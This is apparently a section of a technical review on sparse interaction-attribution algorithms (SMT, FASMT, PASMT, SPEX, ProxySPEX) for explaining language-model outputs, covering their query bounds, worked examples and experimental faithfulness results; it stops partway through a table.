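When there are many nonzero coefficients, the analyst first has to separate them. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang and colleagues adapted aliasing and peeling to the Möbius basis to do this. Their algorithm, the Sparse Möbius Transform (SMT), starts with b pools of features. Each set T has a b-bit label with a 1 for every pool that contains a member of T. For each b-bit string ℓ, the analyst runs a mask that removes every feature that belongs to a pool marked 0 in ℓ and keeps the rest.

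A coefficient survives this mask only if its set has no member in a removed pool, which means that every 1 in its label is also a 1 in ℓ. Writing U(j) for the sum of all coefficients with label j, the output is

u(ℓ) = Σ U(j), over all j ≤ ℓ

This is a Möbius expansion with b features instead of n, so a fast Möbius transform of the 2^b outputs gives the bin sums U(j). The label of a set is the OR of its features' labels, because a pool removes a set if it contains any of the set's features. In the Fourier version, the label is the sum of the features' labels modulo 2.

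To identify the set in a bin, the analyst repeats the batch with one more feature removed from every mask. If the bin is a singleton, its reading falls to zero when the feature belongs to the set and stays the same otherwise. Testing every feature this way takes n more batches. If each set has at most d features, the analyst can instead remove pools of features chosen by group testing, which takes only about d·log n batches. If the reading changes to a different nonzero value, the bin contains a collision, which peeling resolves as in the Fourier case.

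For the six-word film review, Kang and colleagues kept only the four largest Möbius coefficients and recovered them from two hashes with four bins each. With the extra batches, this took 56 outputs, nearly as many as the review's 64 possible masks.

Kang and colleagues proved two bounds. Both assume that the s nonzero coefficients lie at random positions:

- If the positions are uniformly random among all 2^n sets, SMT takes O(s·n) queries and O(s·n²) time. The pools can be single features, because a random set contains each feature half the time. The three hashes must use different features, which limits s to about 2^(n/3).
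- If the positions are uniformly random among sets of at most d features, SMT takes O(s·d·log n) queries. The computing time is s times a power of n.

In both cases the chance of failure is O(1/s).

For the low-order bound, the pools must be large enough that any given pool contains a member of a typical set about half the time. For sets of three features out of 1,000, that means pools of about 206 features. Such a set would almost always miss single-feature pools, so most coefficients would land in the same bin. The proof that pools of the right size spread the labels evenly uses information theory. The best group-testing designs identify T using barely more yes-or-no answers than the number of bits needed to specify T. Nearly every answer must then carry a full bit, which requires the answers to behave like independent tosses of a fair coin. Such designs exist as long as d grows no faster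 than n^0.409.

The low-order bound also holds with noise, under further conditions. The errors in the bin sums must be independent and Gaussian with equal variance, and all nonzero coefficients must have the same absolute value. The algorithm treats readings below a threshold as zero, which makes some group test results wrong, and a noise-tolerant test design corrects them. Kang and colleagues attribute the equal-value condition to limits in group-testing theory and say that in practice the nonzero coefficients only need a minimum absolute value.

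### Interactions that share features

Random placement is the least realistic of these assumptions, and Kang and colleagues list it as a limitation. In a film review, two words with a strong pair interaction are likely to appear together in important three-word interactions too. Such patterns are a problem for SMT, though Kang and colleagues suggest that a more specialised algorithm could exploit them.

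A pool gives the sets {a, b} and {a, b, c} different labels only if it contains c but neither a nor b. For pools of 206 out of 1,000 features, this happens 13% of the time. With seven pools per hash, the two sets share a bin 38% of the time, compared with 1 time in 128 for random labels in the Fourier basis. About 5% of the time they share a bin in all three hashes, in which case peeling never separates them.

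A uniform draw also makes single-feature effects very rare. With 1,000 features, 99.7% of the sets of one to three features are triples, and the pools suit sets of that size. If each of 1,000 words also has its own effect, and each hash uses ten pools, about 100 of the words are in none of the pools and fall into the same bin.

### What SMT recovered in experiments

With 100 nonzero coefficients at uniformly random positions, SMT perfectly recovered functions of up to 1,000 features, and the number of queries grew in proportion to the number of features n. At n = 1,000, it used roughly 100,000 queries, or 10^(−294) percent of all masks.

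Results for low-order functions were less consistent. SMT did not reliably reach perfect recovery at n ≤ 1,000, perhaps because the group-testing guarantees take effect only at larger n. In the test with noise, Kang and colleagues used 500 features, 500 coefficients and 1,000 group-testing pools. Removing each feature once would have taken only 500 pools, so group testing provided tolerance to noise but did not reduce the number of queries in this test.

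They also compared SMT's running time with those of SHAP-IQ, a sampling method for interaction scores, and LASSO on a full list of interactions. The test functions had ten interactions, each involving exactly five features. Above 100 features, only SMT was still feasible.

The tests on real models were much smaller: a breast-cancer classifier with 30 measurements, film reviews of 17 to 38 words, and reading-comprehension passages of 15 sentences. SMT chose the sets, and a regression on random masks then refitted their weights. With the same number of terms, the results were up to twice as faithful as Shapley and Banzhaf values, two standard ways of scoring single features. Kang and colleagues did not refit those values, so a fairer baseline is the best single-feature surrogate, which they did refit. SMT outperformed it on the cancer data and the reviews but differed little from it on the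 passages, probably because one sentence usually contains the whole answer.

None of these inputs needed a sublinear algorithm. A text of 38 words has only 9,178 sets of up to three words, which LASSO can search directly. The experiments support the claim that interactions improve faithfulness, but they provide little evidence on whether SMT can find interactions in a language model's output when n is large. Kang and colleagues later reported in *SPEX* that SMT fails in practice.

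### Searching one bin at a time

An analyst who can choose masks in response to earlier outputs does not need random placement. Schapire and Sellie gave the first provably efficient algorithm of this type in *Learning sparse multivariate polynomials over a field with queries and counterexamples* (1993). Besides making ordinary queries, the learner proposes complete functions and, for each one, receives a counterexample, which is a mask on which the function is wrong, if one exists. The algorithm needs at most n·s + 2 proposals and (n·s + 1)(s² + 3s)/2 ordinary queries. For 1,000 features and 100 coefficients, the limit on ordinary queries is about 515 million.

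The algorithms in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* need far fewer queries. Erginbas and colleagues start with one bin that holds every set, whose coefficients sum to the output on the full input. They repeatedly split a bin into sets that avoid a pool and sets that do not, discarding any bin whose sum is zero.

A mask can exclude sets that contain a feature, but keeping a feature does not limit the output to sets that contain it. The Fully-Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transform (FASMT) solves this by always finding the sets that avoid a pool of features before looking for sets that overlap it, so that it can subtract everything it has already found.

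For example, let n = 4, I({1,2}) = 5 and I({3}) = 2, with all other coefficients zero. The full input gives f(1111) = 7. To keep the example short, each pool below is a single feature.

| Sets in the bin | Split by | Mask | Output | Already found | Sum without the feature | Sum with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1 | 0111 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| without 1 | 2 | 0011 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0, discard |
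| without 1 and 2 | 3 | 0001 | 0 | 0 | 0, discard | 2 |
| with 3, without 1 and 2 | 4 | 0010 | 2 | 0 | 2, so I({3}) = 2 | 0, discard |
| with 1 | 2 | 1011 | 2 | 2 | 0, discard | 5 |
| with 1 and 2 | 3 | 1101 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0, discard |
| with 1 and 2, without 3 | 4 | 1100 | 5 | 0 | 5, so I({1,2}) = 5 | 0, discard |

In the fifth row, the output of 2 comes entirely from {3}, which the algorithm has already found. Subtracting it leaves zero, so every remaining set that contains feature 1 also contains feature 2. The search takes eight of the 16 possible queries.

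The search order ensures that no unknown coefficient interferes. If the algorithm has not yet reached a set outside the current bin, that set touches a pool that the current bin's sets avoid. The mask removes that pool, which also removes the set's coefficient.

Wendler and colleagues' earlier algorithm, SSFT, adds features one at a time, much as in the table, and needs at most n·s − s·log₂ s + s queries. FASMT replaces the single features with pools from Hwang's halving method, so it isolates each coefficient in about d·log(n/d) splits instead of n.

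FASMT has to run its queries one after another. The Partially-Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transform (PASMT) avoids this by using the same pools, from a d-disjunct matrix, for every bin. In each round, it splits all the remaining bins by the next pool, with one query per bin. Each output mixes the sums of several bins, so the algorithm sorts the bins by label, which makes each equation add only one new unknown, and solves the equations in order. At most s bins remain in any round, because each holds at least one nonzero coefficient. After the last pool, each remaining bin holds exactly one nonzero coefficient, and the bin's label identifies the coefficient's set.

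A hybrid method uses fewer pools at the start, just enough to narrow each set to a few times d candidate features, then finishes with FASMT. The table gives the bounds for n = 1,000, s = 100 and d = 3, with base-2 logarithms and unknown constants set to 1.

| Algorithm | Queries | Rounds | Queries in the example | Rounds in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT, random positions | s·d·log n | 1 | 2,990 | 1 |
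| SSFT | n·s − s·log s + s | n | 99,436 | 1,000 |
| PASMT | s·d²·log n | d²·log n | 8,970 | 90 |
| Hybrid | s·d·log n | d·log n + s·d | 2,990 | 330 |
| FASMT | s·d·log(n/d) | one per query | 2,514 | 2,514 |

The number of rounds matters when queries are slow. If each query were a one-hour training run, FASMT would take 105 days. PASMT would run more than three times as many queries but finish in under four days on 100 machines. Both would need exactly reproducible training runs.

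### Counting edges in a hidden hypergraph

Erginbas and colleagues also proved that every deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of s·d·log(n/d)/log s queries in the worst case. In the proof, they consider functions whose coefficients are whole numbers from 1 to s. Specifying such a function takes at least s·d·log₂(n/d) bits. Each output is a whole number between 0 and s², so a query supplies at most about 2·log₂ s bits. FASMT's query count is therefore within a factor of about log s of the best possible.

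The same problem was studied earlier as reconstructing hidden hypergraphs from edge counts. Bshouty and Mazzawi (2010), in *Optimal Query Complexity for Reconstructing Hypergraphs*, proved that O(s·log n/log s) queries are enough for s edges of bounded size, which removes the extra factor of log s. The analyst can fix all of these queries in advance, and the edges can have any real weights. However, the proof shows only that a suitable list of masks exists, and gives no efficient way to find the list or recover the edges from the outputs. The hidden constant also grows exponentially with the edge size, as *Learning Partitions using Rank Queries* (2024) points out.

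Counting edges gives much more information than detecting whether there are any. Detection is still efficient for ordinary graphs, where *Better Bounds For Graph Reconstruction* (2026) cites a result that O(log n) detection queries per edge are enough. For larger edges, Erginbas and colleagues cite a lower bound of (s/d)^(Ω(d)) detection queries. Cut queries count the edges that a chosen set splits. *Query Complexity of Densest Sub(hyper)graph Problems* (2026) proves that replacing one edge count can take exponentially many queries, even when cut queries are combined with queries that check whether a particular set is an edge.

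Erginbas and colleagues tested FASMT on 18 real hypergraphs. Nine came from digital circuits, where an edge is a wire and its nodes are the logic gates it connects. The other nine came from metabolic networks, where an edge is a reaction and its nodes are the compounds involved. These edges overlap in structured ways, so SMT's assumption that they are placed at random does not hold.

The largest circuit has 3,719 nodes and 3,611 edges of up to 16 nodes. The FASMT formula gives about 454,000 queries for it, compared with 13.4 million for n·s. The advantage is smaller in the metabolic networks, which have few edges, some of them very large. The largest network has 1,877 compounds and 38 reactions of up to 331 compounds, and for it the FASMT formula gives about 31,500 queries, compared with 71,000 for n·s. Erginbas and colleagues had removed every reaction that involved at least a fifth of the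 compounds.

### Small effects and cancelling coefficients

FASMT and PASMT discard a bin only if its sum is exactly zero. In a language model, almost every word has some effect, so they would discard hardly any bins, and the number of bins could keep doubling. Discarding bins with small sums would help only partly, because many small effects can add up. Suppose 1,000 words each have an independent effect of 0.01, with random signs, and the algorithm discards sums below 0.1 in magnitude. A bin with 500 of these words typically has a sum of about 0.22 in magnitude, so the algorithm would keep splitting it even though no coefficient in it is important.

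A bin's sum can also be zero because large coefficients cancel. Erginbas and colleagues rule this out by assuming that no group of nonzero coefficients adds up to zero. The assumption holds if all the coefficients are positive, and it holds with probability one if they are drawn from a continuous distribution. Cancellation was impossible in the circuit and metabolic tests, where every edge had a weight of 1, and in the synthetic tests, where the weights lay between 1 and 2.

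Redundant features can make Möbius coefficients cancel. Suppose a prompt states the same fact in two sentences, and the output is 1 if at least one of them remains. This is an OR function, with coefficients I({1}) = 1, I({2}) = 1 and I({1,2}) = −1. The output is 1 both for the full input and after removing sentence 1, so the coefficients of the sets containing sentence 1 sum to zero, and FASMT discards all of those sets. It then finds I({2}) = 1 and stops. The resulting surrogate predicts 0 when only sentence 1 remains, but the true output is 1.

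The result can also depend on which feature the algorithm tests first. In the earlier example of a backup attention head, the coefficients were 1 for the main head, 0.7 for the backup and −0.7 for the pair. If the algorithm starts with the main head, it recovers all three coefficients. If it starts with the backup, removing that head changes nothing, so the algorithm discards both the backup and the pair.

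SMT can make a similar mistake. If none of a hash's pools contains either sentence, all three coefficients of the OR fall into one bin. The bin's reading is 1, and removing either sentence alone doesn't change it, so SMT treats the bin as a singleton and reports a constant term of 1.

Wendler and colleagues encountered cancellations in SSFT, which fails on graph cuts when every edge has the same weight. Their remedy, SSFT+, replaces each output with a random combination of outputs. For the Möbius expansion it would be

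g(S) = f(S) + Σ cᵢ·f(S without i), over all features i

with random weights cᵢ. This multiplies I(T) by 1 plus the sum of the weights of all the features outside T. In the example with two sentences, the sets containing sentence 1 now add up to c₂ instead of zero, so the algorithm keeps them. After the search, it divides each coefficient by its known multiplier.

Each value of g can take up to n + 1 queries. In simulated spectrum auctions with 98 licences, SSFT had an average relative error of 0.57 for local bidders after about 3,000 queries. SSFT+ recovered their valuations exactly but needed about 229,000. For national bidders, SSFT+ used 3.3 million queries and was no more accurate than SSFT.

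The random combination does not remove every cancellation. If three sentences state the same fact, the sets containing sentence 1 have coefficients of 1, −1, −1 and 1, which sum to zero. The sum is still zero if we remove either sentence 2 or sentence 3. Because g combines only masks that differ by one feature, the sum remains zero whatever the weights are. The effect of sentence 1 appears only if we remove both of the other sentences.

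The expansion that starts from the intact input needs only two coefficients for an OR, but they also cancel, so the search would stop at its first query. Adding a constant to every output prevents the cancellation, because it changes only the coefficient of the empty set. For a pure OR, the search then finds both terms, no matter how many sentences state the fact. If the prompt also contains ANDs, new cancellations can occur in this expansion.

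Bshouty and Mazzawi's theorem allows weights of either sign, so cancellation does not increase the number of queries needed for interactions of bounded order. Their proof works because coefficients that cancel on one random mask rarely cancel on many. FASMT and PASMT, however, permanently discard a bin based on a single sum. Erginbas and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm can work without the assumption.

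## SPEX: error-correcting codes as masking patterns for language models

The adaptive Möbius searches fail when almost every feature has a small effect, as is usual in a language model. SPEX (Spectral Explainer) instead uses the Fourier basis with bins and peeling, and it tolerates many small coefficients. Kang and colleagues built it from Li and colleagues' noise-tolerant algorithm, which in its original form "fails for all problems we consider in this paper". Kang and colleagues don't explain how it failed, but it assumes randomly placed coefficients and independent errors, which don't fit language models.

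SPEX keeps the three hashes and the small Fourier transforms. It changes the choice of masks and the way the analyst reads a bin.

### Shifts taken from a code

Each hash gives every feature a random b-bit label. With b = 8, the usual setting, the coefficients fall into 256 bins. In a 1,000-word input, about four words share each label, so their single-word coefficients land in the same bin.

The larger change is in the shifts. Each shift toggles a set of features, which reverses the sign of every coefficient that contains an odd number of them. Toggling one feature at a time would take 1,000 extra batches for 1,000 features. Kang and colleagues instead choose the sets with a BCH code, an error-correcting code named after Bose, Chaudhuri and Hocquenghem. In such a code, the sender adds check bits to a message, and each check bit is the parity of some of the message's bits. The receiver can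 then locate and correct up to t wrong bits.

Here the message is the string k, which has a 1 for every feature in the unknown set. The sign of each shifted reading gives one check bit of k, but the analyst never sees k itself, so the analyst writes n zeros in its place. If the set has three features, this guess is wrong in three places, and the decoder corrects them as if they were transmission errors.

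For example, one small code that corrects a single error has four features and three shifts, which toggle {1,2,4}, {1,3,4} and {2,3,4}. The table gives the sign of each shifted reading relative to the unshifted one.

| Set in the bin | Toggle 1, 2, 4 | Toggle 1, 3, 4 | Toggle 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty set | + | + | + |
| {1} | − | − | + |
| {2} | − | + | − |
| {3} | + | − | − |
| {4} | − | − | − |
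| {1,2} | + | − | − |

Three shifts are enough to tell the four single features apart, but the pair {1,2} gives the same signs as {3}. Identifying pairs requires a code that corrects two errors, and such a code needs more shifts.

Kang and colleagues prove the general condition. The decoder recovers k if

(number of wrong signs) + |k| ≤ t

The experiments use t = 5, so the decoder can recover a pair despite up to three wrong signs and a triple despite up to two, but a set of five only if every sign is right. The decoder never changes more than t bits, so at this setting SPEX can't output an interaction of more than five features, however strong it is.

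Because SPEX looks only for small sets, the number of shifts is at most t·log₂ of the code's length, or 55 for 1,000 features.

### Reading a bin full of small coefficients

With 1,000 features, each bin holds 2^992 coefficients, and a singleton would require all but one of them to be exactly zero. SPEX instead looks for a bin in which one coefficient dominates and treats the rest as noise. It divides each shifted reading by the unshifted one and records a 1 if the ratio is negative and a 0 if it is positive. The small coefficients together sometimes outweigh the large one and produce a wrong bit. If this happens in the unshifted reading, almost all the bits are wrong, and the decoder can't read the bin until peeling removes some of the interference.

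The condition makes larger sets much harder to find. Suppose the rest of the bin behaves like normally distributed noise with a standard deviation half the size of the large coefficient, and the unshifted reading has the right sign. Each of the 55 bits is then wrong with a probability of 2.3%. If the errors are independent, the chance of meeting the condition is:

| Features in the set | Wrong signs allowed | Chance of recovery |
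|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 99% |
| 2 | 3 | 96% |
| 3 | 2 | 87% |
| 4 | 1 | 64% |
| 5 | 0 | 28% |

Reducing each ratio to a single bit also throws away information about how reliable its sign is. The closer a ratio is to zero, the more likely its sign is wrong. SPEX therefore uses a soft-decoding method called Chase decoding. It tries strings of bits from most to least plausible, flipping the least certain bits first, and accepts the first string that the code can decode. This can recover a set even when more signs are wrong than the condition allows. Kang and colleagues chose a simple soft decoder and mention that faster ones exist.

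Two checks guard against false discoveries. First, the decoded set must have the label of the bin it came from. A random wrong set would pass this check only one time in 256. Second, the readings must match the signs expected for that set, with a correlation above 0.9. If this is an ordinary correlation, the coefficient accounts for at least 81% of the energy in the bin's readings. The printed formula is probably a misprint, because it divides by the squared length of the readings, which would make the result depend on the units of the output.

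SPEX then estimates the coefficient by multiplying each reading by its expected sign and averaging, so that the other coefficients mostly cancel. If several hashes find the same set, it combines their estimates. It peels the result from all three hashes and tries those bins again. Unlike plain peeling, SPEX can revise its estimates. If a later round finds the same set in what remains, SPEX adds the correction to the earlier value. It stops when no bin yields anything new.

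The recovery condition covers only one bin. Kang and colleagues leave a theoretical analysis of the whole algorithm to future work, so the evidence that it finds the important interactions comes from experiments.

### What it costs in queries

With C hashes, 2^b masks per batch and p shifts plus one unshifted batch, the number of queries is

C · 2^b · (p + 1)

BCH codes come in lengths of 2^m − 1, so the number of shifts rises in steps. The table uses the experimental settings C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5.

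| Features | Shifts | Queries | Pairs at the top of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–11 | 20 | 16,128 | 55 |
| 12–36 | 27 | 21,504 | 630 |
| 37–92 | 35 | 27,648 | 4,186 |
| 93–215 | 40 | 31,488 | 23,005 |
| 216–466 | 45 | 35,328 | 108,345 |
| 467–973 | 50 | 39,168 | 472,878 |
| 974–1,992 | 55 | 43,008 | 1,983,036 |

These exact counts are somewhat higher than the rough formula of 3,840·log₂ n gives. Pairs outnumber queries only when there are at least 267 features. The threshold is lower for higher orders, at 55 features when counting all sets of up to three features and 20 when counting all sets of up to five.

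For inputs with up to 14 features, the budget is larger than the number of possible masks, so the analyst could run every mask and compute the exact spectrum.

SPEX needs 43,008 queries to explain one output for a 1,000-word text, or at least 43 million tokens of input. Nearly doubling the text to 1,992 words adds no queries, although each query becomes longer. Kang and colleagues list the number of queries as a limitation and suggest that choosing masks adaptively, instead of fixing them all in advance, might reduce it. Lowering b from 8 to 4 cuts the number by a factor of 16, but leaves only 16 bins per hash.

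### Faithfulness on reviews and reading comprehension

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three datasets:

- Sentiment has 160 film reviews in eight length groups of 20. The features are words, and the model is a version of DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, tuned to classify reviews.
- DROP has 100 passages with questions that require counting, adding or sorting. The features are again words.
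- HotpotQA has 100 questions whose answers combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. The features are sentences.

For DROP and HotpotQA they used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model, with its weights compressed to 8 bits.

Three of the comparison methods give each feature one score. The Banzhaf value estimates the average effect of adding a feature to a random mask. LIME fits a sparse linear model that gives more weight to masks close to the full input. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which divide the output on the full input among the features. Faith-Banzhaf fits a weight for every AND up to a chosen order. All methods used the same number of masks. The table gives average R² on 10,000 new random masks per input, as printed in the February 2025 preprint.

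| Dataset and number of features | SPEX | LIME | Banzhaf | SHAP | Best Faith-Banzhaf (order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 1.00 (4) |
| Sentiment, 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.98 (3) |
| Sentiment, 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.68 | −0.25 | 0.90 (2) |
| Sentiment, 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.66 | −1.17 | – |
| Sentiment, 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.63 | −3.94 | – |
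| Sentiment, 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −6.77 | – |
| Sentiment, 512–1,023 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.61 | −4.78 | – |
| Sentiment, 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 | −17.31 | – |
| DROP, 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.53 (2) |
| DROP, 64–127 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.02 | – |
| DROP, 128–255 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 | – |
| DROP, 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.44 | −5.29 | – |
| DROP, 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.48 | −0.23 | – |
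| HotpotQA, 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.38 | −1.09 | 0.84 (4) |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.72 (3) |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.59 (2) |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.31 | – |

SPEX beats every single-feature method in every group. On inputs of 64 or more features, its R² is 0.04 to 0.24 higher than that of the better of LIME and Banzhaf. The abstract of the published ICML version gives the advantage on large inputs as "up to 20%", which is a difference in R², not a relative improvement. For the longer reviews, the paper's chart and the July 2025 conference poster show slightly smaller gains than the table implies, such as 0.09 instead of 0.12 for the longest reviews.

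SHAP's R² is often negative because Shapley values are not designed to fit the model's output when half of the input is masked. Banzhaf values and LIME are therefore the more meaningful baselines.

SPEX has mixed results against methods that list every interaction. Third-order Faith-Banzhaf does better on HotpotQA prompts of 16 to 31 sentences (0.72 against 0.67), and the second-order version is slightly ahead on 32 to 63 sentences (0.59 against 0.57). On reviews of 16 to 31 words, the third-order version leads by 0.01, although a caption in the paper describes SPEX as ahead of all baselines on this dataset. With about 20 inputs per group, gaps of 0.01 or 0.02 could be due to chance. The 0.05 lead on HotpotQA is easy to explain, since a 31-sentence prompt has 4,992 sets of up to three sentences and 21,504 queries are plenty to fit a weight for each.

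The table has no Faith-Banzhaf results beyond 63 features, where Kang and colleagues considered the interaction methods too slow. Yet a 127-word review has only 8,001 pairs of words, and SPEX used 31,488 queries on it. A regression on all pairs would have been feasible on a large computer and would show how much of SPEX's 0.21 lead over Banzhaf on reviews of 64 to 127 words requires a sparse search. At that length, the experiment shows that interactions matter, but not that SPEX is the best way to find them. The case for SPEX is stronger at 1,000 words, where there are 499,500 pairs.

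### The variation that remains

The surrogate misses 29% of the variation in the model's output on the longest reviews, 33% to 52% on DROP, and 13% to 43% on HotpotQA. We can't tell from R² alone whether the output depends on many small coefficients, depends on interactions of more than five features, or is sparse but needs more queries.

SPEX found an average of 370 coefficients on the shortest reviews and 82 on the longest. Since no set has more than five features, 82 coefficients can involve at most 410 words, so most words in a review of over 1,024 have no effect in the surrogate. By Li and colleagues' calculation, three hashes of 256 bins have room for about 630 coefficients when there is no noise. SPEX is therefore probably limited by the small coefficients, which hide anything of moderate size, rather than by the number of large ones.

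More queries can improve SPEX's fit. In a follow-up paper, *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ran SPEX on 20 samples each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task until R² passed 0.9. They don't say how many queries this took. The sentiment task used reviews of 256 to 512 words, a length at which SPEX reached an R² of only about 0.76 in the original experiments. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail if the output has no sparse structure.

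### Removing features and finding labelled sentences

R² measures prediction accuracy on masks that remove about half of the input. A second test starts from the full input. Kang and colleagues use each surrogate to find the r features whose removal should change the output most, with r from 3 to 7. They then remove those features and measure the real change as a fraction of the original output.

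On inputs of 32 to 63 features, SPEX performed about as well as the second-order interaction methods on Sentiment and better than all other methods on DROP and HotpotQA. On inputs of 64 to 127 features, it beat the single-feature methods. On Sentiment, removing a few words from a review often changed the score by more than its original size. But on DROP and HotpotQA, even the best choice of features to remove changed the output by at most about 1.4%, so the ranking there depends on very small differences.

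Butler and colleagues repeated the removal test with 8·n·log₂ n masks per input. Sentiment was the only dataset on which SPEX beat LASSO with single features. On HotpotQA, this budget was far below the original one, at roughly 3,000 to 7,000 queries for 64 to 128 sentences. On DROP, where passages had 256 to 512 words, it was 16,384 to 36,864 queries, compared with 35,328 to 39,168 originally. SPEX therefore failed to beat a simple linear model on DROP with about half to nearly all of its original budget. The paper's main text and appendix name different versions of Llama, so it isn't clear which one this test used.

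HotpotQA also comes with human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question, at most three in these examples. For each method's ten strongest interactions, Kang and colleagues computed the average share of sentences that were labelled. With 1,344, 5,376 and 21,504 queries, SPEX scored 8.8, 9.2 and 6.2 percentage points higher than the third-order alternatives, with all scores at roughly 30% or below. In one prompt of 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest third-order interaction consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences. The question was on which weekday a certain magazine appears, and the prompt had the magazine's name in one article and the day in another.

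This measure gives a single labelled sentence the same full score as a correct triple, so a method could do well by finding the relevant sentences one at a time, without detecting that the model combines them. The labels also mark the sentences a person would need, which may not be the ones the model used, because the model might answer from memory or from a misleading sentence.

### Two altered trolley problems and a photograph

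Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to debug a wrong answer. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people, which leaves no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model by OpenAI, still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a strong negative interaction among four words, the two occurrences of "trolley" plus "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the familiar version of the puzzle.

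In their 2026 overview, Butler and colleagues report a follow-up check in which replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero. This test is better evidence than R² because it changes the prompt in a way the masks did not. It doesn't prove that the four words act as a unit, though. That would also require replacing only "pulling" and "lever", a test they don't report.

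Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also usually got this puzzle wrong, but for a different reason. It was right 11.8% of the time, and SPEX gave negative weights to many words in the last sentence, which mentions that the reader hasn't stretched yet. Deleting that sentence raised the accuracy to 20.8%, even though the sentence contains an argument for the correct answer.

Kang and colleagues asked a vision-language model what was shown in a photograph of a dog with a basketball. SPEX found positive interactions between the patches showing the dog and those showing the ball. It also found negative interactions between different parts of the dog, which indicate redundancy, since one part is often enough to recognise the dog. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that going through lists of interactions by hand is slow and that each type of input needs its own way of displaying them.

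### Tests by other groups

Later work mostly uses ProxySPEX, a successor by the same group that needs about a tenth as many queries. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) compared interaction methods on 54 datasets and included ProxySPEX as a baseline, but not SPEX. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) cites SPEX as a way to find the important interactions, then uses ProxySPEX for that step. These studies provide little evidence on whether other researchers would get similar R² values for SPEX, or whether it would do as well on newer models.

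*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) proposes five levels of evidence for interpretation methods and discusses SPEX among the methods that have trouble reaching some of these levels. The fourth level requires tests on at least dozens of varied tasks, whereas the main SPEX experiments cover three datasets and two small models. Yu is also an author of *SPEX*.

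## ProxySPEX: boosted trees as a cheaper route to the spectrum

SPEX needs tens of thousands of queries partly because its design treats all small sets of features of the same size alike. Butler and colleagues observed that when a high-order coefficient is large in a language model, the coefficients of its subsets are usually large too, a property they call hierarchy. Their algorithm, ProxySPEX, uses this property by fitting decision trees to the outputs for random masks and computing the Fourier coefficients of the trees.

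### Measuring hierarchy

The measurements start from a list of the k largest coefficients. The first version of *ProxySPEX* defined a direct subset rate. For each set on the list, the analyst removes one feature at a time and computes the share of these smaller sets that are also on the list. The empty set has no features to remove, so its share is defined as 1. The rate is the average of these shares over the list.

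The later version uses two other measures. The staircase rate is the share of sets that the analyst can build from the empty set, one feature at a time, without leaving the list. The strong hierarchy rate is the share of sets whose subsets are all on the list. For a list of four sets, the results are:

| Set on the list | Direct subset rate | Staircase rate | Strong hierarchy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
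| empty set | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {1} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {2} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {1,3} | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 7/8 | 1 | 3/4 |

The list includes {1} but not {3}. The set {1,3} therefore counts toward the staircase rate, which requires only one path from the empty set, but not toward the strong rate, which requires both {1} and {3}.

On 20 samples from each of two tasks, one with film reviews and one with images and captions, the direct subset rate was above 80%. The staircase rate was close to 100% for every k that Butler and colleagues tried, while the strong rate fell somewhat as k grew.

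These rates describe the surrogates that SPEX fitted, which may be more hierarchical than the models themselves because SPEX is more likely to miss an isolated set of five features than a single feature. Each surrogate had an R² above 0.9, so the missing coefficients account for less than 10% of the variation, which limits the possible distortion.

A list made up mostly of single words also scores well automatically. Suppose it has the empty set, 150 single words, and 49 pairs of words that don't appear on the list individually. All three rates are then 75.5%, even though none of the pairs fits the pattern.

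### From random masks to coefficients

ProxySPEX draws masks uniformly at random, so the analyst can run the model on them in parallel or reuse existing runs. It then fits gradient-boosted trees, with the mask bits as inputs and the model's outputs as targets. The first tree predicts the outputs, and each later tree predicts the remaining errors. The algorithm adds only a small fraction of each tree's prediction, 1% or 10% in these experiments, so no single tree dominates.

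Butler and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation to choose the maximum depth (three, five or unlimited) and the number of trees (500, 1,000 or 5,000). The implementation in the open-source library shapiq also samples masks uniformly, but makes the tuning optional.

The next step converts the trees into Fourier coefficients without any approximation, as in *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation*, by Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause. A leaf has a single coefficient, its value, on the empty set. Where the tree splits on feature i, the procedure combines the coefficients of the two branches:

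F(T) = (F_removed(T) + F_kept(T)) / 2

F(T ∪ {i}) = (F_removed(T) − F_kept(T)) / 2

In the two-word film review, the scores were 0.2 with neither word, −0.6 with "never" alone, −1.0 with "fails" alone, and 1.0 with both. A tree fitted to these scores might split first on "never". If it makes no further split when "never" is missing, that leaf predicts the average of 0.2 and −1.0, which is −0.4. When "never" is present, the tree splits on "fails" and predicts 1.0 with "fails" and −0.6 without it.

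| Set | "Never" removed | "Never" kept | Whole tree | True coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
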